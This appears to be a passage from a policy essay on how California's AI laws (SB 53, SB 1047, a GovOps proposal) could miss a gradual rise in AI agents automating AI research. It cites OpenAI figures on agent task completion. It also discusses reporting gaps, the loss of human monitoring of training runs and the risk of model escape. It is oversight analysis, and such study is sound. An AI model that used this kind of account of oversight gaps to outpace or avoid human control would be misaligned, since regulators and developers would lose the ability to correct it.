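A more gradual danger might never produce an incident to report. Suppose a developer's models do more of its AI research each month. Each new model speeds up work on the next, while staff have less time to test each one and understand less about how it was made. All this could happen without anything breaking, a model disobeying, or an outside company calling about a problem.

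OpenAI's own figures show that part of this process is under way. *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that in October the company's agents, working without human help, completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

The share of tasks completed doesn't measure how fast research is moving. Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and may have become better at picking ones the agents can do. Or they may be giving the agents harder tasks than in March, in which case the figures understate the improvement. In a September post with the same main title, OpenAI acknowledged that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably be slower than such measurements suggest.

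The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Their success at monitoring is useful, but people may then spend less time watching training runs themselves, and watching is one way they might notice that something is wrong.

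Even so, the share doubled in seven months, which is fast compared with SB 53's reporting schedule. If it grew at a steady rate, it was about 31 percent in June and 42 percent in September. A developer that sent Cal OES a summary at the end of June would not have owed another until the end of September. Just before the second summary arrived, the state's latest figure would have been 11 percentage points too low.

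That assumes the summary contained the figure, but a developer could assess the risk of a model escaping without saying how much research its agents do.

The problem gets worse if AI speeds up research. If agents made a developer's research three times as fast, the developer would make nine months' worth of progress in a quarter. It might train a model, use it to build a successor and begin testing the successor between two summaries. Officials would receive reports as often as before but see fewer of the steps in between.

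More frequent reports, such as the monthly ones in Becker's bill, would help. But OpenAI published its October figures 18 days after the month ended, though no law required it to. Anyone in state government could read them, but no California law specified what should happen next.

In this version, decision-making fails first. OpenAI had measured the change and told the public, but nobody had decided in advance what level of automation would warrant a slowdown. In its September post, OpenAI wrote that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Those people work for the company, which aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

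SB 1047 would have done little to change this. Its incident reports would not have covered a gradual trend, and its annual audits would have been too infrequent to track one. The bill's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm could in theory have applied, but the Attorney General would have struggled to show which month's progress had made the risk unreasonable. A developer could have included a limit on automated research in its shutdown protocol, but would have had little commercial reason to do so.

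The GovOps proposal addresses the problem more directly with a standby power to cap automated AI research. Ziosi and colleagues also list recursive self-improvement among the challenges California still has to address after SB 53. Officials would need to decide what evidence would persuade them to use the cap, preferably before a developer's progress made the decision urgent.

Developers' disclosures of computing power would give them only part of that evidence. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, while Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. A developer should be able to count spending on this scale easily. But if next year's agents can do twice as much research with the same chips, the computing power a developer discloses could stay flat while its research speeds up.
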